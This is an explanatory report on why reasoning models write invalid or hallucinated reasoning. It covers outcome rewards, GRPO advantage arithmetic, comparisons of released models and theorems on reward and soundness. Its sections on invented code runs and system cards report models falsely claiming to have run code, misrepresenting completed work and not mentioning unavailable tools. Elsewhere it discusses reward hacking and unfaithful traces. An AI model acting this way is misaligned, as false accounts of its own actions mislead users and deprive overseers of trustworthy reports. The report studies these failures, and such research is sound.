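# Why reasoning models produce false or invalid reasoning: training objectives and other causes

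## What counts as a reasoning error, and how reasoning models are trained

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These steps are called the trace, or chain of thought. Developers usually train these models on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which the prompt asks for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. During training, the score of DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

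The traces are less reliable than scores like these suggest. Some contain invalid steps or made-up facts, even when the final answer is right. A popular explanation, which may apply to only some of these errors, is that training rewards right answers regardless of the reasoning before them.

### Four kinds of error

A trace can contain an invalid step and still end in the right answer. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AIME. Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite nonempty set whose largest element belongs to A. His list has 2,024 sets, and the question asks for the sum of the elements of A. There are 2^(a−1) sets with largest element a, so the solver has to write 2,024 as a sum of distinct powers of two. This gives A = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, with sum 55. The model instead used 2^(a−1) − 1 for the count. It tried {1}, {1, 2},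 {1, 2, 3} and so on, found no set that fitted, and settled anyway on {1, …, 10}, whose elements also sum to 55.

Ding and colleagues call a response a flawed positive when its final answer matches the reference answer but at least one step is logically invalid. The flawed share is the fraction of right-answer responses that are flawed positives. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts flawed positives into six types, including the "Miracle Step", a jump to the result that human annotators could not connect to the text before it. Deciding whether a step is invalid takes some judgement, and the paper's annotators set aside four problems they could not assess with confidence. Ding and colleagues also found that many judge models (language models that mark the steps of a trace) flagged trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. The measured flawed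 share is higher when the judge is stricter.

Hallucination is a different failure, in which the model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. In a trace, this might be an invented theorem or an invented action, as when a model that cannot run code writes "I ran this in Python and got 42". The deduction that follows may be valid even though its premise is false or unsupported.

Some questions have no answer, or none that the given information determines. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, removed a necessary detail from a competition problem. In the original, consecutive integers starting at 1 are on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The solver has to find the erased number, which is 7, and the integers run to 69. Without the starting point, the question no longer has a unique answer. The model wrote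 that there were 18 numbers, which nothing in the question supports, and arrived at 37. The integers from 27 to 44 with 37 erased fit the description, but so do 1 to 69 with 7 erased. The appropriate response is abstention, which Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, use to mean anything from "I don't know" to hedging or asking for clarification.

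Finally, a trace may fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines this unfaithfulness as a divergence between the internal computation and the written reasoning. In another example from Ding and colleagues, the divergence is nearly visible in the trace itself. The problem is to find a number k. After an algebra slip, the model derives the wrong cubic equation, tries k = 5, gets 60 instead of the required 0, and writes that 5 is not a solution. It then discusses other methods and gives 5 as its final answer, which is correct but does not follow from the written derivation.

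These categories overlap, since that last response is also a flawed positive and the assumption of 18 numbers on the blackboard is also a hallucination. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different tests. A reader who knows enough mathematics can find an invalid step by checking the algebra, but detecting an unfaithful trace usually takes an experiment on the model because its algebra can be correct.

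### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Training begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as a product of conditional probabilities:

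P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The formula has no term for truth, so a sound proof and a confident wrong answer on a forum are both text to predict. This stage produces the base model.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example responses, which it learns to imitate token by token. For a reasoning model, the examples are worked solutions, which other models may have written. A known weakness of imitation is exposure bias, which Srivastava and Aggarwal discuss. During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding text in the example, but in use it continues from its own earlier text, including any mistakes.

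In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, called rollouts, instead of from examples. A scoring procedure gives each response a reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. If the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, the company uses large-scale reinforcement learning to train its o series to reason in a chain of thought.

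DeepSeek-AI describes its procedure in much more detail, for two models. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore started with thousands of example traces in a conversational style, applied reinforcement learning, went back to supervised fine-tuning with selected samples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe. So in most reasoning models, the reward acts on habits already formed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which makes its effect hard to isolate in the finished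 model. The effect is slightly easier to isolate in R1-Zero because it had no supervised fine-tuning.

### The outcome reward and the GRPO advantage

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In its simplest form, R = 1 if the answer is right and R = 0 otherwise. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain that every token before the last earns zero, and the last earns the score for the whole response. They attribute the problem of credit assignment (working out which steps deserve the reward) to the sparsity of this reward. A process reward depends on the quality of the intermediate steps.

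The algorithm still has to turn one score per response into an adjustment for every token. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of rollouts for the same question, and each rollout receives an advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Without safeguards, the update would change the log-probability of each token in proportion to A. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives the same A. The safeguards are a clipping rule, which limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and usually a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Neither safeguard depends on whether a step is valid.

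Suppose a model writes four rollouts for the problem about Alice and Bob. The second follows the real response above, and the other three are invented.

| Rollout | Trace | Answer | R | A, for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct count, correct set | 55 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Wrong count, wrong set {1, …, 10} | 55 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Correct count, correct set, slip in the last addition | 54 | 0 | −1 |
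| 4 | Wrong count, wrong set {1, …, 11} | 66 | 0 | −1 |

The group mean is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 away from it. The standard deviation is therefore also 0.5 when the variance is computed by dividing by the group size, as in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). This gives advantages of +1 and −1. Every token of the flawed positive gets +1, including those of the wrong count, as does every token of the sound solution. Rollout 3's reasoning is correct until the final addition, but the update makes all of it less probable. Using rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, as Ding and colleagues do, does not help, because dividing by the standard deviation yields the same advantages.

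The mix of right and wrong answers in the group does matter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the standard deviation shrinks when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, which makes the advantages larger. If only one of 16 rollouts on a hard question is right, the formula gives it an advantage of √15, about +3.9, and each of the others about −0.26. If that right answer was a lucky guess, training reinforces it almost four times as strongly as it would in the group of four. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

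The arithmetic shows only that an outcome reward does not discourage an invalid step when that step precedes a right answer. It does not prove that invalid steps become more common over a whole training run, because a wrong count usually leads to a wrong answer, and in those rollouts it receives a negative advantage.

GRPO can also use process rewards. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, a second model scores each step, and the algorithm normalises the scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, so Rollouts 1 and 2 could receive different advantages. These advantages depend on the scorer's accuracy. According to *DeepSeekMath*, roughly 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of step-by-step judgements by trained annotators, are wrong. DeepSeek-AI decided against learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because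 of reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

The two types of reward are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. R1-Zero's reward included a term for putting the reasoning inside the right tags, weighted equally with the accuracy term, and R1's reward also favoured traces in a single language. Both terms depend on the trace, but neither checks its logic. The reward that Tsvilodub and colleagues propose combines an outcome term with a process term, which penalises reasoning that continues after the trace has established whether the question lacks crucial information. This process term targets wasted effort and would not catch a wrong count of sets, so a reward described as a "process reward" does not necessarily check whether the steps are valid.

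### Candidate causes

The first of four candidate causes is the training objective, meaning what each stage of training optimises. This includes both the reward and next-token prediction. A base model can produce flawed positives before it is trained with any reward, as in the response to the Alice and Bob problem.

The second candidate is the data. Pretraining data may have included the answer to a test problem, which the model can then reproduce regardless of what its trace contains, or the model may have been trained to imitate flawed worked solutions. Another candidate is the network's architecture. The network performs a limited amount of computation per token, so a calculation can be too long for it. It also builds each new token on its own earlier text, so an early mistake can carry through to the end.

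The last candidate cause is the conditions of use: the prompt, the randomness of sampling, and the space for reasoning. DeepSeek-AI lowered the sampling temperature, which controls that randomness, from 1 to 0.7 in its second round of reinforcement learning because higher values produced incoherent text. One experiment in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer, capped the reasoning trace at between 512 and 4,096 tokens and then forced the final answer to begin. A model that jumps to an answer in that setting may do so because of the token limit.

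These causes are hard to separate. Pan and colleagues warn that the choice of algorithm, the selection of data and the sampling procedure all confound the measured effect of a reward. Sometimes one cause also works through another. For example, developers often build fine-tuning data by rejection sampling. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, they keep a model's own responses if the final answer is right, which lets through flawed positives, responses that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A model trained on this data learns to imitate responses selected by their outcomes, even though it has never received an outcome reward.

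### Created, amplified or preserved

"Training caused this error" can mean three things. Training created the error if the model did not make it before the training stage in question. Training amplified the error if the model already made it and now makes it more often. Training preserved the error if the model already made it and training failed to remove it. Ding and colleagues report a case of preservation, in which the share of flawed reasoning hardly changed during reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues report a case of amplification, in which models answered unanswerable questions more often after reinforcement learning than before.

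Whether training creates, preserves or amplifies an error always depends on the stage being considered. Pretraining may create a habit of guessing that fine-tuning preserves and reinforcement learning amplifies. An outcome reward that only preserves an error contributes less to it than one that creates or amplifies it, but the choice of reward still matters because a different one might have removed the error.

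Creation is the hardest to demonstrate. *DeepSeekMath* sampled K answers per question from a model before and after reinforcement learning. Training made the majority-vote answer correct more often, but it did not improve the chance that at least one of the K answers was right. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning seemed to raise the probability of responses that the model could already produce. Hu and colleagues find the wider literature divided, with some studies supporting that reading and at least one reporting solutions that the base model did not produce. The same difficulty applies to errors. If an error is missing from 1,000 samples of an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence, so later training may have strongly amplified a rare error rather than created a new one.

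The choice of denominator can also change whether training appears to have made the problem worse. Suppose that accuracy rises from 20% to 60% during training while the flawed share stays at 30% of correct answers. Flawed positives then rise from 6% to 18% of all responses.

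## What comparisons of released models show

### The rise on PersonQA

Reinforcement learning came under suspicion in April 2025, when OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that made up facts about people more often than its earlier ones. OpenAI measured this with PersonQA, an internal test in which answers to questions about people are checked against public facts. In the system card for the two models (a report on their safety tests), OpenAI (2025) put the hallucination rate at 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1, an older reasoning model, and 14.8% for o3-mini. The new models were better at some mathematics and programming tasks, so it was natural to suspect that training on problems with checkable answers had made them somewhat less truthful.

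OpenAI was less sure of the cause. It had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge. It wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate and more hallucinated claims, and that the cause needed more research.

The other figures in the card fit this comment. OpenAI also reported accuracy on PersonQA and on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers. If accuracy and hallucination rate are both shares of all questions, as their sums suggest, subtracting both from 100% gives the share that a model neither answered correctly nor hallucinated on, presumably mostly because it declined to answer.

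| Test | Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Hallucinated, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered far more of the questions than o1 did, with 12 percentage points more correct answers and 17 points more hallucinated ones. As a share of the answers given, hallucinations rose from 25% to 36%, far less than the doubling in the headline figures. The extra questions were probably the ones o1 was least sure about, and any model that started answering them would get many wrong, so the rise does not mean that o3 knew less. On SimpleQA, where o1 already answered about nine questions in ten, the hallucinated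 share of answers differs by only three points between the two models.

An outcome reward could still be responsible, since training that gives no reward for "I don't know" favours guessing. But the use of reinforcement learning alone would not easily explain the rise, because OpenAI trained o1 with it too, and o3-mini, which had the lowest PersonQA rate of the four, belongs to the same series. If reinforcement learning caused the rise, something about it must have changed between the models, such as the amount, the rewards or the problems. The o3 system card does not describe any such change.

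Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, which limited what outsiders could check. He also doubted that the change deserved dozens of headlines.

### Invented code runs

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported a different kind of hallucination in the same month. It had tested a pre-release version of o3 using conversations written by its staff and automated agents, with another language model playing the user to elicit false claims. The model could not run code in these conversations, but it often wrote that it had. In one, it wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the numbers into its answer.

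Transluce offered several hypotheses. One is that outcome rewards encourage guessing, because a confident guess sometimes earns the reward and an admission of ignorance never does. Another is that models invent explanations for reasoning they can no longer read. OpenAI removes earlier traces from the context (the text available to the model as it writes) on later turns of a conversation. If the user then asks how the model obtained a number, the model may make up a plausible method, such as running Python code.

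This hypothesis is fairly easy to test without retraining the model, because the traces are removed when the model is used. A developer could leave the earlier traces in the context and count the invented code runs again. But the hypothesis cannot explain a false claim in the model's first reply, because the trace for that reply is still in the context.

Halstead and Westover suggest how a reward could favour such claims directly. If a user asks a model to follow a particular procedure in its reasoning, a reward model (a model trained to score responses) that is given only the output cannot check whether the procedure took place. Other things being equal, it will therefore give the highest score to a response that claims to have followed the instructions. The false claim improves the expected reward only if the real procedure would have led to the same output. Halstead and Westover tested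 this with code for prime factorisation. When they added a comment that the input number was prime, o3-mini misreported its reasoning more often. This fits their account, but a model could also have learned the habit from human text, since people skip work when they already know the result.

Some of o3's false claims are hard to explain by any reward. In one case, the model said it had needed a weekend to read documents it had read in 36 seconds. Few users would prefer the longer time, but a person given the same documents might well have said they needed a weekend, which suggests that the model was imitating people, as it learned to do in pretraining.

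### Three training pipelines

The PersonQA comparison involves a handful of models from one company. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and groups the reasoning models by training method. Some were trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by RLVR, some with RLVR alone, and some with fine-tuning alone, usually on traces from a larger reasoning model (distillation).

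The tests were SimpleQA, with 4,326 questions, and TriviaQA, with 17,944. TriviaQA normally supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question, but Yao and colleagues left it out, so the models had to answer from memory. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers.

| Training | Non-reasoning model → reasoning model | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and RLVR | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
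| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RLVR only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1 distillation | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
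| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1 distillation | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1 distillation | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1 distillation | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models trained with the full pipeline gained accuracy on both tests. The models trained with only one stage mostly lost accuracy, and the average score across the two tests fell for every one of them. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it.

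These comparisons measure only accuracy, so a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that invents an answer. Judged by accuracy alone, o3 is better than o1, scoring 59% on PersonQA compared with o1's 47%, but its hallucination rate was twice as high.

The comparisons also use different baselines. Yao and colleagues compared all the reinforcement-only models with their base models, but only one of the full-pipeline models, GLM-4-Z1-32B. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which had already had its own instruction training, because running the base model would have cost too much. For Qwen3-32B, they switched the reasoning mode off and on in the same model, which measures the effect of writing a trace, not the effect of training. GLM-4-Z1-32B scored 0.6 points higher than its base model on SimpleQA, a gain of about 26 questions that could be chance, and 2.7 points higher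 on TriviaQA, which is too large a gain to be chance.

The cleanest comparison in the table is between two reasoning models that started from Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 5.6 points after reinforcement learning alone and by 1.1 points after distillation alone. Both models also lost accuracy on SimpleQA, and the reinforcement-only model again lost more. However, the two developers used different training data, and no full-pipeline model in the comparison started from the same base.

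Yao and colleagues also checked the wrong answers for two specific failures. In flaw repetition, the model keeps returning to the same mistaken idea in different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. In think-answer mismatch, the answer contradicts the trace. For example, one distilled model named Freddie Keppard in its trace as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz group, but answered Fred Hager. (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as correct, although the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.) Using a judge model, they found flaw repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA and a mismatch in 4.6%, compared with 5.6% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Both failures were more common in the reinforcement-only model, but more than three-quarters of its wrong answers showed neither.

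Most of the errors therefore need another explanation, and Yao and colleagues propose poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and its chance of being right. They asked each model every question ten times and measured its confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. They computed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. This error fell from 0.146 in GLM-4-32B-Base to 0.12 in its reasoning model, but rose from 0.114 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero. Two models with only fine-tuning also became less well calibrated.

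Another experiment is much weaker evidence. Yao and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They report that the probe's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and conclude that the model had lost information about its own uncertainty. But those figures are identical to the model's TriviaQA scores before and after training. Nine of the ten probe accuracies in the paper match TriviaQA scores in this way, which suggests that the two sets of numbers were mixed up. The lowest probe accuracy, 15.5%, would also be odd for a yes-or-no classifier, since reversing its predictions would give 84.5%.

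Their more useful check tests whether training damages factual recall simply by changing the network too much. If it does, the models that changed most should do worst. The average change from the base model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was nearly 300 times as large for GLM-4-Z1-32B as for DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B gained accuracy while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA. The ratio is only a rough guide because the networks differ, but the amount of change cannot be the whole explanation.

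Other researchers dispute the favourable result for the full pipeline. Hu and colleagues cite Li and Ng, who found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after supervised fine-tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models do better on complex problems but can hallucinate more than other models on simple questions that need no reasoning.

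### Whether the rise continued

In OpenAI's later tests, factual errors have generally become less common, though not with every release. According to the news site Aigazine, the company's system card for GPT-5.2 reports that 1.1% of claims were incorrect for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%. The tests used prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the responses. These rates cannot be compared with the 33% for o3, which comes from a different test, PersonQA.

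OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a much newer reasoning model, released in September 2026 and also trained through reinforcement learning. OpenAI reran conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the specific error the user had reported. The improvement was largest at settings that allow little reasoning. However, this test may overstate a new model's improvement. If some of the reported errors came from Sol, the test includes conversations chosen because Sol had failed on them, but none chosen because Astra had.

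The same card has figures closer to what Transluce found. OpenAI gave the models coding tasks selected to provoke false reports about completed actions, available tools or checks on the work. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra did. In another test, where the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. So invented actions were still a measurable problem in 2026, but a model trained with reinforcement learning produced far fewer of them than its predecessor.

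This is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning inevitably brings more hallucination, but it doesn't show whether the reward matters. OpenAI penalises cheating in training, and it attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes that range from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Either a better reward or better data could therefore have produced the whole improvement.

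Results on harder factual questions are less reassuring. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, favours admitting uncertainty over guessing. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4 answered about half the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of about 89%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so GPT-5.4 answered roughly 45% of all questions wrongly and did not answer about 5%.

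By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave 12.1% wrong answers and 55.2% "Unsure" on a multilingual factual test, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card. By AA-Omniscience's formula, its hallucination rate would be about 18%. The tests differ too much to rank the two models, but strong recent models can have rates as far apart as 89% and 18%. The tendency to guess that separated o3 from o1 persists and still varies greatly between models.

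### Human marks for proofs

Tests of this kind check a short answer or a factual claim, so they would miss flawed positives, which are correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. A proof is a better test of the steps because a human marker has to follow the whole argument and gives little credit for a true conclusion if the argument has a gap.

In March 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute, had leading reasoning models write proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experienced judges marked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and all the others earned less than 5%. Many of these models did well in competitions that ask only for a number. The Olympiad problems are much harder, so either their difficulty or training that rewards the number could explain the difference.

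Four months later, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the competition's coordinators marked its written proofs. Google had trained this model with reinforcement learning as well, using material that included multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore write sound proofs, at least when the training goes beyond matching final answers. The judges marked only the finished proofs, though, and a model can write a sound proof after making many mistakes in its reasoning trace.

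### What else differed between the models

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they worked with released models and did not control the training data, the number of training steps or the other settings. The groups of models they compared also differ in purpose. Companies use the full pipeline for their flagship models, while developers mostly use reinforcement learning alone to produce intermediate models or for research. A research team that cares only about mathematics may never notice that its model has become worse at trivia, but a company with a general-purpose chatbot probably will, and can add suitable training data. DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning examples, for instance, included factual questions. The full pipeline may therefore do better partly because companies use it for products rather than research models.

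Model size also complicates the comparison. The two reinforcement-only models with 7 billion parameters lost 29.9 and 20.1 points on TriviaQA, while the one with 32 billion lost 5.6. Size cannot be the only factor, since GLM-4-Z1-9B is nearly as small and gained accuracy. But three reinforcement-only models are too few to show how much of the loss comes from size and how much from the missing fine-tuning.

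Tool use is especially relevant when models claim actions they did not take. o3 and o4-mini can browse the web and run Python within their reasoning traces. A model that often runs code in one setting may also claim to have run code in another setting where it has no code tool. An older model with less experience of tools might make fewer such claims for that reason alone, regardless of how it was rewarded in training.

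Prompts also vary, so two developers testing the same model could easily report different amounts of hallucination. Yao and colleagues gave base models and chat models the same three example answers to show the format, which may help a base model more than one that has already learned to answer questions. OpenAI tested for false reports without the standard instructions that discourage them in its products, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

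Even a perfectly matched pair of released models usually can't show how much each stage of training contributed, because developers usually publish only the final model. GLM-4-Z1-32B, for example, scored 2.7 points higher on TriviaQA than its base model after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning might have added five points and reinforcement learning removed some of them, or the reverse, and we can't tell which without a checkpoint from between the two stages. The distilled models don't fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because although they had none of their own, they learned from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with it.

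## What theory predicts when only the answer is rewarded

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of an outcome reward. A mathematical model of training can isolate it, because everything else is fixed by assumption. The published theorems seem to conflict. One implies that rewarding right answers makes reasoning sounder, and another that it amplifies errors. Much of the conflict arises because some results average over all unsound traces, while others cover only the unsound traces that reach the right answer.

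### The condition for sound traces to gain

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. They count a trace as correct if it is logically accurate and complete. This report calls such a trace sound. Let p be the share of sound traces among the model's rollouts for one question, a the probability that a sound trace ends in a right answer, and b the probability that an unsound one does. The condition is then a > b.

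The proof takes a few lines. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, the mean reward is

μ = pa + (1 − p)b

and the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Wen and colleagues assume a group large enough for the mean and standard deviation in the GRPO advantage to settle at these values. A sound trace earns a on average, so its average advantage is (a − μ)/σ. For an unsound trace it is (b − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

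sound: (1 − p)(a − b)/σ

unsound: −p(a − b)/σ

If a > b, the first expression is positive and the second negative, so the update makes sound traces more probable.

Suppose a model has not memorised the answer to a question, and 30% of its traces are sound. Sound traces give the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 20% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Sound traces get an average advantage of about +1.00 and unsound traces about −0.43.

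With a memorised question, the model often recalls the answer and makes up a derivation around it, which in this example gives the right answer 70% of the time. When it derives the answer instead, it makes more mistakes and is right only 60% of the time. With p still at 0.3, the mean reward is 0.67. The average advantage is now about −0.15 for sound traces and +0.06 for unsound ones, so training favours the made-up derivations. Wen and colleagues concede that biases from pretraining may coincidentally give the right answer and that training could then reinforce them. They suggest that human feedback or guidance from outside the model's own responses may be needed. How often models recall answers in practice has to be measured in experiments.

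The example of the memorised question relies on a slightly loose definition of a sound trace. If every step is valid and nothing is missing, the answer should nearly always be right, apart from slips such as miscopying the final number or running out of space. Under that strict definition, a is close to 1 and a > b almost always holds. b can more easily exceed a if "sound" describes the method, so that a real derivation with an arithmetic slip still counts as sound.

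The algebra works for any division of traces into two groups. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer in training. Their argument is that if long traces are right more often than short ones, training makes long traces more common. Likewise, if traces that falsely claim to have run code were right more often than the others, an outcome reward would favour them, even if the false claim contributed nothing to the answer.

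The condition holds exactly when sound traces are more common among rollouts with right answers than among all rollouts, which is easier to test. These shares are 66% and 30% for the unfamiliar question, so the condition holds, and 27% and 30% for the memorised one, so it fails. The test requires marking the soundness of traces that ended in wrong answers as well as those that ended in right ones.

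*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same expression by studying answer checkers that make mistakes. Its key quantity, J, is the rate at which the checker accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. The gap in average advantage between good and bad responses is J/σ. An outcome reward is in effect an unreliable checker of soundness. It accepts sound traces at rate a and unsound ones at rate b, so here J = a − b.

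In Rad and colleagues' model, bad responses die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. Noise in the checker affects only how fast this happens, as long as it does not change the sign of J. To test this, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

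Applied to soundness with a and b held fixed, their model predicts that sound traces disappear for the memorised question while accuracy rises from 67% to 70%, so accuracy alone would suggest a modest improvement. For the unfamiliar question, it predicts that unsound traces disappear instead. This second prediction holds only if all unsound traces rise and fall together, including those that reach the right answer.

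### What the average hides

For the unfamiliar question, there are four kinds of rollout:

| Trace | Answer | Share of rollouts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 27% | +1.20 |
| Unsound | Right | 14% | +1.20 |
| Sound | Wrong | 3% | −0.83 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 56% | −0.83 |

The average for unsound traces is negative because four out of five end in a wrong answer. The fifth reaches the right answer despite its unsound reasoning, which makes it a flawed positive, and it gets +1.20. Flawed positives make up 14 of every 41 right answers, or 34%.

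An error-amplification theorem published in August 2026 concerns this kind of rollout. It comes from Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG-R1*, a paper about training models to search for information over several steps. Suppose a rollout has T steps and earns a reward r. Jiang and colleagues assume that every step receives an equal credit of r/T, whatever it contributed. They then consider an erroneous step, one that made success less likely. To a first approximation, the update multiplies the probability of that step by

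1 + η(r/T)‖g‖²

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the step's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest. The factor is greater than 1 whenever the reward is positive, so the erroneous step becomes more probable. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such errors grow steadily over training.

The calculation for a single rollout is right as far as it goes, although it leaves out the effect of the other steps' updates on the same parameters. The conclusion about a whole training run does not follow. The same erroneous step also appears in rollouts that fail, and it competes with other steps that the model could have taken at that point. Suppose that the model keeps a separate adjustable score for each possible next step. The expected change in a step's score is then proportional to

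π(Q − V)

where π is the probability of the step, Q is the chance of a right answer after it, and V is the chance of a right answer before the model has chosen a step.

If a single step decides whether a trace for the unfamiliar question is sound, the expected change is proportional to 0.7 × (0.2 − 0.41), or about −0.15, for the unsound step and +0.15 for the sound one. An error that reduces the chance of success therefore becomes less likely on average, as in Wen and colleagues' theorem. Jiang and colleagues' result differs because they consider one successful rollout instead of the average over all rollouts. They say in a footnote that they ignore GRPO's normalisation, but that doesn't explain the difference, since the formula above also uses the raw reward.

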